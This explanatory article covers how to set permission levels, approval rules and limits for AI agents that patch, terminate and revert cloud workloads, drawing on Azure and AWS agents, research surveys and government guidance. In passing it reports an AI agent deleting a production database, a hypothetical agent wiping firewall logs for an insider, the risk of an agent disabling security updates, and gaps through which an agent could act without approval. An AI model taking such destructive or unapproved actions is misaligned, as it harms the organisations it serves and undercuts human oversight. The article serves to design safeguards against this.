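# Setting limits on AI agents that patch, terminate and revert cloud workloads

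## What a remediation agent changes in a cloud system

A remediation agent is an AI system that investigates security and reliability problems in a cloud system and can change the live system to fix them. A cloud system runs on computers that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google and controls through software commands. The agent acts on workloads, which are running pieces of software. It may install a corrected version of a program, stop a program that misbehaves, or replace a suspect one with a fresh copy from a trusted template. Engineers have had scripts for these actions for years, but with an agent, a language model reads the evidence and chooses which action to take.

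### The running system and its description

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer. It runs its own operating system, and one physical server can host many virtual machines. A container packages a program with the libraries and files it needs, and is lighter because it uses the core of the host machine's operating system. Both start from an image, which is a stored copy of the software in its starting state. The image doesn't change while the workload runs. Anything that the program or an intruder writes inside a container is normally lost when the container is deleted, but records in an outside database remain. Replicas are identical copies started from one image, and a busy service runs several so that one can fail without customers noticing.

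Companies that run hundreds of containers use an orchestrator to start and stop them, and Kubernetes is the best known. An engineer describes what should be running, such as four replicas of the payment service from version 12 of its image. *Controllers*, a page of the Kubernetes documentation, compares what happens next to a thermostat. The description is the setting on the dial (the desired state), and the containers now running are the room temperature (the current state). Small programs called controllers keep comparing the two and act to close the gap, which is called reconciliation. Reconciliation never finishes, and a large system may never reach a stable state, which the documentation treats as normal.

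Reconciliation can undo a fix that changes only the running copies of a workload. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that when someone deletes a Pod, which is Kubernetes' wrapper around one or more containers, a controller creates a replacement. The replacement comes from the same image, so deleting a Pod can fix one that has hung but can't remove a security hole in the image. A correction made inside a running container lasts only until a controller replaces that container. Lasting changes have to go into the image or the description, so anyone who sets limits on an agent needs to know whether it can write to those or only to the running copies.

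Virtual machines often have a written description too. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes tools such as Terraform, which take a file declaring the intended machines and networks and work out the commands to produce them. Some edits to the file, such as attaching an extra disk, alter a machine while it runs. Others destroy the machine and build a new one. Even an edit to a single attribute can do this, such as changing a machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper kind that the provider can take back.

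### One finding, from alert to fix

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated operations, uses a payment service as a worked example that shows the whole loop. The fault is an ordinary bug, not an attack.

The loop begins with detection. Monitoring software raises an alert because payments have become too slow. The alert describes a symptom and is silent on the cause. (In a security case the alert might come from a scanner that has found a vulnerable library in an image, or from a sensor that has noticed a strange process.)

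The agent then has to diagnose the fault. Suppose a new release of the payment service keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program stalls while it tries to free some, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service retries the slow calls, and the extra traffic slows everything further. The agent has to trace this chain backwards. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an agent that does this for Kubernetes alerts. It fetches a piece of evidence, examines it, and decides whether to fetch another or report. A budget caps the number of queries, and a gate rejects any report that lacks a minimum set of evidence. For a container that keeps crashing and restarting, that minimum is the state of the Pod and the container's logs.

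The agent then chooses an action. Restarting the payment containers empties their memory and lowers the response time for a while, but the cache starts filling again at once. Reverting to the previous release removes the cause. To revert, the agent changes the image version in the description, and the controllers replace the replicas.

The last step is to check that the service has recovered, which is easy to do badly because a restart would look like a success a minute later. Zhao and colleagues count the service as recovered only when its response time is back within target and the queues in the services that depend on it have returned to an acceptable state.

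Suppose the same alert fires on another day, with no new release, because one replica has hung after a network fault. Restarting the replica is the right response. Reverting to the previous release would remove a working version for every customer, along with any security fix it contained. A script that always responds to "payments slow" with a restart, or always with a revert, will therefore fail on one of the two days.

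A script can revert a workload if somebody released a new version in the last hour and restart it otherwise. Where the cases are few, such a script is probably better than an agent, since a person can read it beforehand and know what it will do. But the branches multiply. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), which draws on studies of production outages, reports that the same cause can produce different symptoms, one incident can combine several causes, and incidents that look alike can be unrelated. Kubernetes' own control loop doesn't solve this problem because, as Fussell points out in *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question* (2026), a developer wrote its logic in advance, so it cannot choose a novel next action.

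An agent can go back from deciding to looking. Having seen memory climb, it may ask when the climb began, and then what changed at that hour. Zhao and colleagues treat this return to observation as the defining difference from a fixed pipeline, and they write the agent's position down formally. At each moment $t$ the agent makes a decision $d_t$, which may be a query, a test, an action, a request for a human decision, or a stop. One condition applies to actions:

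$$d_t = a_t \;\Rightarrow\; a_t \in A_t^{\text{allowed}}$$

If the agent decides on an action $a_t$, that action must belong to the set of actions it may take without a new human decision. This set does not grow when more evidence makes the agent surer of its diagnosis. Somebody has to write the set down, however good the model is.

The same loop applies to security, and so does the danger of treating a symptom. Memory and processor use also climb when an intruder runs their own software inside the container. A restart then removes the intruder's program, but it destroys traces that an investigator would want and leaves open the hole the intruder came through. Unlike a leaking cache, an intruder may also mislead the agent deliberately, by tampering with the logs it reads.

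### Patch, terminate and revert

Patching replaces vulnerable software with a corrected version. On a virtual machine, an agent can do this in place by updating the faulty package and restarting the program that uses it. For containers, the agent usually rebuilds the image with the corrected library and lets the orchestrator replace the replicas. Either way the program's code changes, and its behaviour may change too, including behaviour that other services depend on. A patch doesn't change data or settings, and it doesn't undo what an intruder has already done. Stolen passwords still work, and a program that the intruder planted on a machine patched in place is still there.

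Terminating a workload means stopping a running container or machine. The requests it was handling fail or have to start again elsewhere, and the contents of its memory are lost. The image and the description don't change, so Kubernetes promptly starts a replacement. To keep the service down, somebody must edit the description, for instance by setting the number of replicas to zero, which is a much larger change than stopping one copy. A gentler option is to isolate the workload by cutting its network access while leaving it running, so that an investigator can still examine its memory.

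Reverting replaces a running workload with one started from a known-good image, meaning an image that has passed stated checks of origin, integrity and vulnerability. The previous release of the payment service qualifies only if its image has passed those checks, even if it ran well last week. Reverting replaces all of the workload's software at once and discards anything written inside the old copy. It does not change outside databases, passwords or network rules, so if an attacker has altered customer records, the clean workload will go on serving the altered records. An older image also brings back older bugs, and the older program may be unable to read data that the newer one has stored.

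Replacing a virtual machine can itself go wrong. Yang and colleagues asked four simple agents to change a virtual machine from "standard" to "spot". The agent that used Terraform did best because the tool handled the destruction and rebuilding by itself. The other three had to save an image of the old machine, destroy the machine, and create a new one from the image, and they failed more often. They failed at the saving step, when the old machine still existed. The experiment was small and used models of the GPT-4 generation, so the failure rates mean little for current agents, but the order of the steps is still as dangerous because the agent destroys the old machine before creating the new one.

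### The cost of waiting and the cost of a wrong fix

The case for letting an agent act quickly rests largely on how slowly organisations fix things now. The most widely quoted numbers come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and this is now the most common way in. (The percentage leaves out breaches that stemmed from staff errors or from insiders misusing their access.)

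Verizon measured how quickly organisations fix the flaws in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Every organisation has a reason to fix these flaws first, because attackers are known to use them. The median time from detection to a complete fix was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws, down from 38%. GitLab (2026), which sells a software development platform and a remediation agent for it, cites both medians to argue that fixing must now happen "at machine speed".

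The numbers support a weaker conclusion than that. They cover everything the organisations' scanners found, whether or not it was in a cloud workload, and they don't show how much of the 43 days went on writing the fix, testing it, waiting for approval or not getting round to it. Verizon mostly blames volume, as the median organisation had 16 such vulnerabilities to deal with, up from 11. In every year since 2022, between 60% and 70% of the instances were still open after a week, however mature the organisation. An agent that prepared and tested patches around the clock might well lower that share, even if a person approved every patch.

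Faster approval does not help with every vulnerability. Nearly half of those in the catalogue that showed any exploitation over the past year were attacked almost every day, and 80% of this persistent group had been public since before 2024. An afternoon spent on approval would have made no difference to those older flaws. Delay matters more for new ones. According to Verizon's press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), attackers' use of AI has shrunk the time to exploit a known vulnerability from months to hours. If so, leaving an approval request in someone's inbox overnight could give attackers enough time to exploit the flaw.

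A fix may itself cause an outage. A patch can break a service that depended on the old behaviour, and a mistaken termination can remove the last healthy replica. Orchestrators cannot repair some kinds of damage, such as when an AI agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS.

An agent that finds a fault may still fail to repair it, or repair it too late. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of live Kubernetes applications for 90 minutes while about 60 faults arrived, with around six active at any moment. Agents earned points for grouping the alerts correctly, then for locating the cause, then for repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. The agents often found the cause but almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active. The test was severe, because each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes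 and the agents got a turn every two minutes. Tian and colleagues note that the best agents fixed up to 78.5% of the isolated incidents in SREGym, an earlier benchmark. The faults were bugs, bad settings and failing infrastructure, so neither figure measures success against attackers. The gap between locating and repairing probably also applies to attacks, since the agent must make the same kinds of change to the same kinds of system.

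Vendors say their agents already act alone. Palo Alto Networks' *Why the Future of Cloud Security Is Agentic* (2026), a product announcement from February, claims that one agent detects malicious processes and terminates them in milliseconds, and that another immediately reverses unwanted changes to production settings. The announcement does not report how many legitimate processes were stopped by mistake. The actions are also smaller than they may sound, since a process is only part of a container and reverting a setting changes much less than replacing a workload.

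The systems described in published research act much less independently. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and found 14 that only advise, six that investigate without changing anything, and two that can make changes. Neither of those two had a controlled comparison of production outcomes. Commercial products may be ahead of published research, but a buyer can't tell that from an announcement.

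Vendors are more careful about patches. The Palo Alto Networks agent that writes them only opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone must merge. Customers can choose which other actions need an analyst's approval. GitLab's agent also writes a fix and runs the tests, then developers review the result.

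## Listing the actions and giving each a permission level

Before a remediation agent changes anything, someone has to write down what it may do. A workable list has one entry per action, giving the operation, the target, the environment, the maximum number of targets, and the conditions that must hold before the agent acts. The two entries below are for an online shop that runs four replicas of its web tier in production. The numbers are examples.

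| Field | Replace a hung web replica | Revert the web tier |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Delete one Pod, so that its controller starts a replacement | Change the image version in the description to the previous release |
| Target | Web tier | Web tier |
| Environment | Production | Production |
| Maximum | One Pod in ten minutes, three in a day | Four replicas, one at a time, once a day |
| Conditions | The Pod has failed its health check for two minutes; the other three replicas are healthy; no security alert is open on the Pod | The fault began within an hour of a release; the previous image is known-good; going back removes no security fix |

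The operation in each entry should describe an effect, because one command can have several effects. For instance, an entry that permitted "updates" to a workload's description would let the agent set the number of replicas to zero as well as change the image.

The maximum needs a time period as well as a number. An agent limited to terminating one Pod per request can still leave the web tier with no running Pods by repeating the request faster than the replacements start.

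Software has to be able to check each condition from fresh data, so "the other three replicas are healthy" can be a condition but "the agent is confident of its diagnosis" can't. The condition about security alerts is meant to preserve traces left by an intruder. If any condition fails, the agent escalates, meaning it hands the decision to a person.

### Typed actions and free commands

A typed action is a small program with a name and a fixed set of inputs, such as `restart_replica(service, replica)`. The program rejects any service that is not on its list, and the agent can make only the changes that someone has written a program for. With free command-line access, the agent can write any command and the system runs it.

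Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent is an agent for keeping services running on the Azure cloud. According to Microsoft, it can run any command that a person could type into `az`, Azure's command-line tool, as long as the agent's own account has the rights. It can therefore make repairs that nobody foresaw, without the customer having to build a tool for each one. The drawback is that nobody can review all the possible actions beforehand. Microsoft's examples of commands that change things range from restarting a web app to granting someone a new access role.

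Microsoft narrows this freedom by making the agent refuse `az` commands that delete or remove anything, and all commands for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys. Customers can add their own rules, as Microsoft's *Tool access policies* explains. A rule matches the text of a command, so `bash(az * delete *)` blocks any Azure deletion that the agent types into a shell. But the text doesn't reliably show what a command does. Scaling a service down to zero replicas stops it just as deleting it would, and the command doesn't contain the word "delete". Python scripts need a separate rule, because the shell rule doesn't cover them.

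*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a hypothetical example. An organisation gives a patching agent broad write access to the files on company devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its access allows both. If it had been limited to a closed list containing only the typed action `install_patch(device, package, version)`, it could not have deleted the logs, but it could still have installed the patch for someone with no authority to request it.

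A closed list can also lack the repair that an incident needs. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested AWS DevOps Agent, the equivalent from Amazon's cloud division. It can perform only the operations on a list that AWS maintains. Takayama deleted a firewall rule so that an application could no longer reach its database. The agent's plan included adding such a rule, but it couldn't do so because that operation wasn't on the list. In a second test, a network route was missing. Adding a route was on the list, and the agent made the repair after Takayama approved it.

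For changes to a live system, the closed list is still the better choice. If a needed action is missing from the list, a person has to spend time making the repair, but an agent that can run any command can do irreversible damage. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that operate networks and cloud services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) also recommend typed tools with a limited scope and advise against broad shell access as the default. They warn that an agent can still pick the wrong tool, or keep calling one after the task is complete.

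An agent can still be allowed to propose any command for a person to review. If the same proposal proves useful several times, an engineer can turn it into a typed action. The agent can also have broader permission to read than to write, as long as passwords and customer data are kept out of its reach.

### The four permission levels

Every entry also gets a permission level, which sets how far the agent may go with that action. For a patch to the payment service, the levels work like this:

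- Observe: the agent reads the system and reports that the payment image contains a vulnerable library.
- Propose: the agent writes the corrected version and opens a pull request, and someone else decides whether to use it and carries it out.
- Act after approval: the agent prepares the change, waits until a person has agreed to that particular change, and then makes it.
- Act within limits: the agent makes the change without asking, as long as every condition in the entry holds, and reports it afterwards.

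One agent can hold all four levels at once, each for different actions. Any action it must never take stays at observe or propose.

Each permission level depends on two separate settings. Access rights determine which requests the cloud will accept from the agent's account, and the approval rule determines whether the agent must ask before sending one. An agent with wide rights and a strict approval rule is safe only while every route to a change goes through the approval step. If somebody misses a route, the agent can use all its rights through that route without approval. Narrow rights limit what an agent can change, but they don't prevent badly timed actions. For example, an agent that has rights only to the web tier and needs no approval can't reach the database, but it may restart the web tier during a sale.

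At the observe and propose levels, the agent's account should not have the right to make the change. If it does, only the agent's own software prevents it from making the change. Some designs go further and give that right to a separate program that carries out approved proposals.

### Rights, modes and approvers in Azure SRE Agent

In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, the agent's rights are separate from its run mode, which determines whether it asks before making a change. When a customer creates the agent, Azure creates an account for it and the customer chooses the account's rights. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, Reader rights let the agent inspect resources and logs. Privileged rights also let it change the kinds of resource it finds in the resource groups (named collections of cloud resources) that the customer has assigned to it. In Review mode, the agent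 proposes a change and waits for someone to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it.

Privileged rights with Review mode therefore correspond to "act after approval", and Privileged rights with Autonomous mode correspond roughly to "act within limits". Reader rights with Autonomous mode are harder to classify. The agent's account can't make the change, so the agent asks an administrator to lend it their own rights for that one operation. An administrator who agrees without much thought can let the agent do much more than Reader rights allow.

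An agent with Reader rights can also do slightly more than observe. With either choice, the agent can close Azure Monitor alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, which can hold many resource groups. A security team should check this before treating such an agent as harmless, because closing an alert can hide an attack.

Microsoft also gives people different roles. A Standard User may ask the agent for a change, but only an Administrator may approve it. In Microsoft's example, an engineer asks for a fix to a setting, the agent drafts a plan, and a manager approves it before the agent carries it out. But an Administrator can both request and approve a change, so a company that wants two people involved has to arrange that itself.

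Any user can also add a rule that allows a command for a single conversation, and a matching command then runs at once, even in Review mode. Microsoft offers this for an on-call engineer who has already checked the command. Read literally, "any user" includes people who are not allowed to press Approve, so they could use such a rule to get a command run unless an administrator has denied it everywhere.

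A rule that requires the agent to ask for approval does not guarantee that a person will review the request, because in Autonomous mode the system approves it automatically. A deny rule holds in both modes, but an administrator can override it with a hook, a custom check that runs before the agent uses a tool. Hooks can also add restrictions. A subordinate agent that the main agent starts cannot pause for a person, so if a hook requires approval before a command runs, the system blocks the command, according to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*.

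Microsoft shows the approval buttons for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a service, but the agent sends emails, posts to Teams and queries outside data without them unless the customer adds controls. During an attack, a message in the wrong channel could warn the intruder or expose customer data. The agent can also start automated workflows on GitHub, and a workflow that deploys software also changes production. Customers should test whether starting one triggers an approval request.

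Microsoft's defaults have moved towards autonomy. In July 2025, Microsoft required approval for any action the agent took on a customer's behalf. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Run modes* listed Review as the default for incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a type of incident. By June 2026, the documented default for those plans was Autonomous, although Microsoft still recommended Review for production incidents and security alerts. The June page also calls Review the default mode, but that applies only where a plan has no mode of its own. Microsoft may have changed the default again, so anyone writing a plan should check the current page and set the mode explicitly.

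Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch what the agent recommends for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous only for triggers where they consistently approve the agent's proposals. Starting slowly is sensible, but the number of clean runs of each action matters more than the number of weeks, because a busy service might produce dozens of hung replicas in a month and not one intrusion. The switch also applies to a whole response plan. If a customer makes a plan autonomous because they trust the agent to restart a slow service, the agent may also scale the service or change its settings without asking, unless other rules restrict those commands.

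### How AWS handles approval

AWS's agent gained the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026, later than Microsoft's. In December 2025, AWS had advised customers to give its agent read-only rights. By June 2026, AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* described an agent that began investigating incidents by itself and proposed a plan to fix them.

Takayama's walkthrough, which quotes AWS's documentation at length, shows how this works. The customer gives the agent a role, AWS's term for a set of access rights, and turns the feature on. AWS's ready-made set of rights, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, permits every action in the account except those of nine services, mostly for managing identities and accounts, and it permits a few harmless look-ups in some of those nine. But AWS treats these rights as an upper limit, and the agent never works with the full set. When a person approves a change, AWS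 issues temporary credentials that work only for that operation on that resource, and only if the operation is on AWS's list. AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a reference page for programmers, describes a field that links an approval to the one paused request that prompted it.

Every change needs approval, so this agent's highest permission level is "act after approval". It also refuses some operations even when a person approves them. It won't delete resources such as machines or databases, or alter the boundaries that limit permissions. It also won't start a virtual machine that carries a role, because the machine could then use rights that the agent itself lacks. If a suspect machine needs a role to reach other services, the agent therefore can't start its clean replacement, and the security team needs another tool to complete the revert.

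The AWS design limits the harm from a careless approval because the agent can't use that approval for anything else. But someone has to be available to give it, which Microsoft's Autonomous mode avoids. Takayama staged two network faults and no attack, so the test shows that the mechanism works. It shows little about how often the agent's proposals are right, especially when an intruder is tampering with the evidence.

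### The autonomy ladder and the assurance contract

A customer cannot tell from either provider's settings whether the safeguards are strong enough for the agent's authority. Bilal and colleagues propose judging this by placing agents on a ladder with four rungs. A copilot searches and summarises. An analyst runs diagnostic queries and explains the likely cause. A planner-executor drafts changes and carries out those that use approved, safe tools. A closed-loop agent detects, repairs and checks continuously, within a narrow set of actions. The ladder ranks whole systems, but a permission level applies to one action, so a company may want third-rung safeguards for the web tier while its agent only reads from the database.

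Each rung $k$ comes with what they call an assurance contract:

$$C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)$$

$T_k$ is the set of tools the agent may use, and $R_k$ is the evidence it must collect before it concludes or acts. $G_k$ is the set of gates, which are checks the agent can't bypass. $U_k$ covers how the agent rolls out, undoes and records a change. $B_k$ contains the budgets for time, tool use, uncertainty and risk.

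For the hung web replica, $T_k$ would hold the tools for reading logs and deleting one Pod. $R_k$ would be the failed health checks and the state of the other three replicas. A gate would check the request against the conditions in the entry and approve or reject it. $U_k$ would require the agent to watch the replacement Pod for a few minutes and log the result. $B_k$ would include the limit of one Pod deletion in ten minutes.

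An agent meets the contract on a run only if its record of that run contains all the required evidence and shows that the agent stayed within every budget, passed a gate for each change, and followed the rules for rollout, undoing and logging. A restart that fixes the fault still breaks the contract if the agent never looked at the other replicas. The five-field entry at the start falls short of the contract because it has no field for undoing the change or recording it, and any entry above the propose level needs both.

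Bilal and colleagues then reviewed 185 sources to see how much evidence exists for each rung. Of these, 28 directly tested a language model on this kind of work. Thirteen of the 28 were operational systems: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors. There was less evidence for agents with more authority, which is where a customer needs it most. Five of the seven analysts had worked with production systems or real incidents, but four of the five planner-executors had run only in controlled settings. No system was tested on the full chain of proposing a change, having it independently checked, executing it and undoing it, and none showed broad closed-loop control.

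The counts are small, and nobody outside the team of five repeated the screening. Companies may also run systems they have never described. But Zhao and colleagues' audit supports the same conclusion. The survey covers network and cloud operations in general, so there is probably even less evidence for security work, where an attacker may tamper with the logs. The contract is also a design template, and Bilal and colleagues don't claim that anyone has validated all of its parts.

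### Official advice on human approval

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the main US civilian cyber agency, announced the joint guidance from the six cyber agencies. Under this guidance, the people who design or operate the system decide when an action needs approval, and the agent never does. Agents should not take high-impact actions without prior approval from a person. Its examples of where to require approval include system resets and the deletion of critical records. A person should review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges. An agent that is uncertain should stop and escalate.

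The agencies also recommend explicit prohibitions. They warn that an agent whose goal is to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. "May not disable updates" therefore belongs in a remediation agent's list, alongside the permitted actions.

The guidance is much stricter than the providers in one respect, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out letting an agent change a production payment service, even with approval. Yet the guidance also explains how people should approve high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. The most workable reading is that an agent should start with low-risk tasks and need at least approval for anything more serious. The agencies support giving an agent more freedom in steps and reducing it after failures. They report no experiments,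 so the guidance shows what six agencies agree is prudent but not how well approval works.

### An example for a small shop

Suppose the shop has a web tier that stores no data, a payment service and a customer database. The table gives cautious initial permission levels for an agent with no track record there.

| Workload and action | Test | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Web tier: patch | Act within limits | Act after approval |
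| Web tier: terminate | Act within limits | Act within limits: one replica in ten minutes, the others healthy, no security alert |
| Web tier: revert | Act within limits | Act after approval |
| Payment service: patch | Act within limits | Act after approval by the payments team |
| Payment service: terminate | Act within limits | Act after approval, one replica at a time |
| Payment service: revert | Act within limits | Act after approval by the payments team |
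| Database: patch | Act after approval | Propose |
| Database: terminate | Act after approval | Observe |
| Database: revert | Act after approval | Propose |

In production, the agent may act alone only to terminate a web replica. Web replicas are interchangeable, so losing one causes only a few failed page loads. Patching or reverting the web tier changes the code for every customer, so a person reviews those actions first. If the agent's proposals to revert after a bad release keep proving right, that is probably the next action to let it take alone.

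Stopping a payment replica in the middle of a transaction can leave a customer charged without an order, even if the replicas look interchangeable. The approver should be someone who knows how the service handles half-finished payments, because an on-call engineer from another team may approve a restart just because a graph looks bad.

The database is different because its contents outlast any workload, so starting a fresh copy can't repair a mistake there. In production, the agent can still draft the patch plan or list the services that would lose their connection.

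The test column applies only if the test environment is truly separate from production. If the test database holds copies of customer records, or if test passwords also open production systems, the production column should apply to both. A company could instead calculate a risk score for each case, which would be more flexible, but people can read and debate a fixed table before an incident.

The table and the agent's access rights must also match. The agent's account should have no right to change the production database, so that the database stays protected even if someone switches the agent to Autonomous mode. On Azure, the shop should put the database in its own resource group, because Microsoft lets customers withdraw the agent's rights from a whole group but not remove individual permissions.

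## Bounding what the agent may patch

The shop's table has one patching row per workload, but an agent can close a security hole in four ways. It can install a vendor's update on a running machine, rebuild an image with a newer package, change a setting so that attackers can't reach the flaw, or write new source code. These changes break different things, so each needs its own entry in the list of actions.

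### The four kinds of patch

An agent may install a vendor's update in place. For example, if a shop runs its email server on a virtual machine and the vendor releases a corrected version, the agent installs it and restarts the server. The vendor has tested the new code, but not with the shop's settings or alongside its other software. The update may change a default or bring in a newer version of a library that another program also uses. The restart can also fail, for instance because somebody broke a settings file months ago and nobody has restarted the server since. To catch these faults, the agent should first update a copy of the machine, restart it, and send and receive test messages. After the real update, it should check which version is running as well as which is installed, because a program that hasn't restarted keeps the old library in memory. The entry should name the package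 and version, allow updates to only one machine at a time, and forbid removing other packages.

A rebuilt image is easier to revert, because the old image still exists. But a rebuild can change more than the library the agent meant to update. If the build file, which lists what goes into the image, specifies the latest version of everything, the new image will include every package change published since the last build. Comparing the package lists of the two images reveals these changes. The entry should allow the new image only if the lists differ solely in the named library and the packages it requires. If the image passes this check, the agent can run the service's own tests and scan the image again.

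A configuration change blocks access to flawed code without changing the code itself. The agent might switch off a vulnerable feature, close a network port, or add a rule to a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the service. This is not strictly a patch, but sometimes it is the only option available. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, whose discoverer had agreed to keep it secret for five days while Linux distributions prepared patches. Other people published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

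A blocking rule can turn away real customers or stop only the published form of the attack. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a practitioner's commentary, recommends testing the rule against the known exploit and relevant variants, then confirming that legitimate use still works. Rules that people have written and tested in advance are good candidates for the agent to apply on its own, since it can remove them as quickly as it adds them. Each rule needs a review date, or the organization may forget that it still has to install the real patch. The rule shouldn't expire automatically on that date, because that would reopen the hole if the patch is still missing.

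Source code that the agent writes carries the most risk. Other customers have usually run a vendor's update before an organization installs it, but nobody has run the agent's code. That code may break the program or fail to fix the flaw, and the project's tests often miss both problems.

### How long to wait

Any new patch may be faulty. A team that waits a few days lets other customers find out first, but its own service stays open to attack in the meantime. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this into a model. They compare the expected cost of patching at time $t$ after the patch's release with the expected cost of leaving the system unpatched:

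$$c_{\text{patch}}(t) = p_{\text{fail}}(t)\,e_{\text{recover}} + e_{\text{patch}}$$

$$c_{\text{nopatch}}(t) = p_{\text{breach}}(t)\,e_{\text{breach}}$$

The chance that the patch causes a failure, $p_{\text{fail}}(t)$, falls as other people use the patch without trouble. The chance of a breach, $p_{\text{breach}}(t)$, rises as attackers learn about the flaw. The three $e$ terms are the costs of recovering from a bad patch, of installing the patch, and of recovering from a breach. The advice is to patch as soon as patching costs no more than not patching. If installation is nearly free and a breach costs $C$ times as much as a bad patch, the rule shortens to

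$$p_{\text{fail}}(t) \le C\,p_{\text{breach}}(t)$$

To estimate $p_{\text{fail}}$, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them, and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches. Adam Shostack, a co-author, wrote on a mailing list that about one patch in six was bad, and that most of those were replaced within 30 days. Half of the warnings about bad patches came within 17.5 days. The team could not find good data on $p_{\text{breach}}$, so they suggested patching at 10 or 30 days, where the curve of newly discovered faults flattens.

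Nobody should give an agent those two dates today. They are based on 20 faulty patches from about 25 years ago, and a vendor may revise a patch that broke nobody's system. The trade-off still exists, but a team has to calculate it from its own numbers.

The rule itself also needs a correction. It compares the two risks as they stand on a given day, but the decision to wait depends on how much each risk changes during the wait. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that waiting three days cuts the chance of a bad patch from 4% to 1%, and that a breach costs five times as much as a bad patch. Count the cost of one bad patch as 1, and let $h$ be the daily chance that an attacker exploits the flaw in this particular service. Waiting saves $0.04 - 0.01 = 0.03$ and costs about $3 \times h \times 5 = 15h$. It therefore pays only if

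$$15h < 0.03, \quad \text{that is, } h < 0.2\% \text{ a day}$$

The agent should wait to patch an internal service with a 0.1% daily chance of exploitation, because waiting adds 0.015 in expected losses and avoids 0.03. It should immediately patch an internet-facing service with a 5% daily chance, because waiting would add about 0.75 to avoid the same 0.03.

The original rule goes wrong between these cases. For example, a service might have a 0.5% daily chance of a breach, while the chance of a bad patch falls steadily by one percentage point a day. If the chance of a breach is counted from zero when the patch comes out, the two sides of the rule become equal after a little more than a day. Patching then has an expected loss of about 0.057, including the exposure so far, compared with 0.04 for patching immediately.

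### What is known about the daily chance

Most flaws never reach the 0.2% threshold. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed this year. Even on the very pessimistic assumption that attackers used every one of the exploited flaws against the shop within three days, the average daily chance per disclosed flaw would be below 0.08%. Google can't see every attack, and attackers may yet exploit more of these flaws, but with the illustrative costs above, waiting is the right default when nothing else is known about a flaw.

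Attackers act quickly on the flaws they do choose. The same researchers saw one group exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. According to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*, an attacker who targeted the print-management software PaperCut began work four days after the vendor's advisory and broke into a first victim less than four hours later. Investigators found at least 440 compromised installations. A Symantec analyst quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) said the first reported attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, a flaw disclosed in October 2026, came 19 minutes after disclosure. Amazon had detected one attempt four days before the disclosure.

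Average times to exploitation don't measure $h$, though they sound even more alarming. The Zero Day Clock, a public website, put the average at just over a day in 2026. As Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) points out, the site counts only flaws known to have been exploited, so the hundreds that attackers ignore don't affect the figure. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, estimated the mean for 2025 at minus seven days. The mean is negative because attackers often exploited a flaw before the vendor released a patch. Once a patch for such a flaw arrives, there is little reason to delay applying it to a service that attackers can reach.

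AI has made it quicker to work out an attack from a published patch. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that Anthropic tested six of its Claude models on 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The strongest model, Mythos Preview, produced eight working exploits in about twelve hours. It finished the first within an hour of the patch appearing in the public source code, 18 days before the corrected Firefox reached users. The SC Media commentary describes a working attack on the web publishing system Drupal 51 minutes after the patch came out, although a person had to help the model at one point. Researchers ran these tests, and a working exploit does not mean that a particular organization has been attacked. Even so, defenders can no longer assume that the first few days after a patch will be quiet.

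An agent can collect the evidence needed to tell which cases are urgent. The entry might set a three-day wait by default and cancel it if the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, or if the service is reachable from the internet and a working exploit is public. If two replicas have the same flaw and only one is reachable, the agent should patch the reachable one first.

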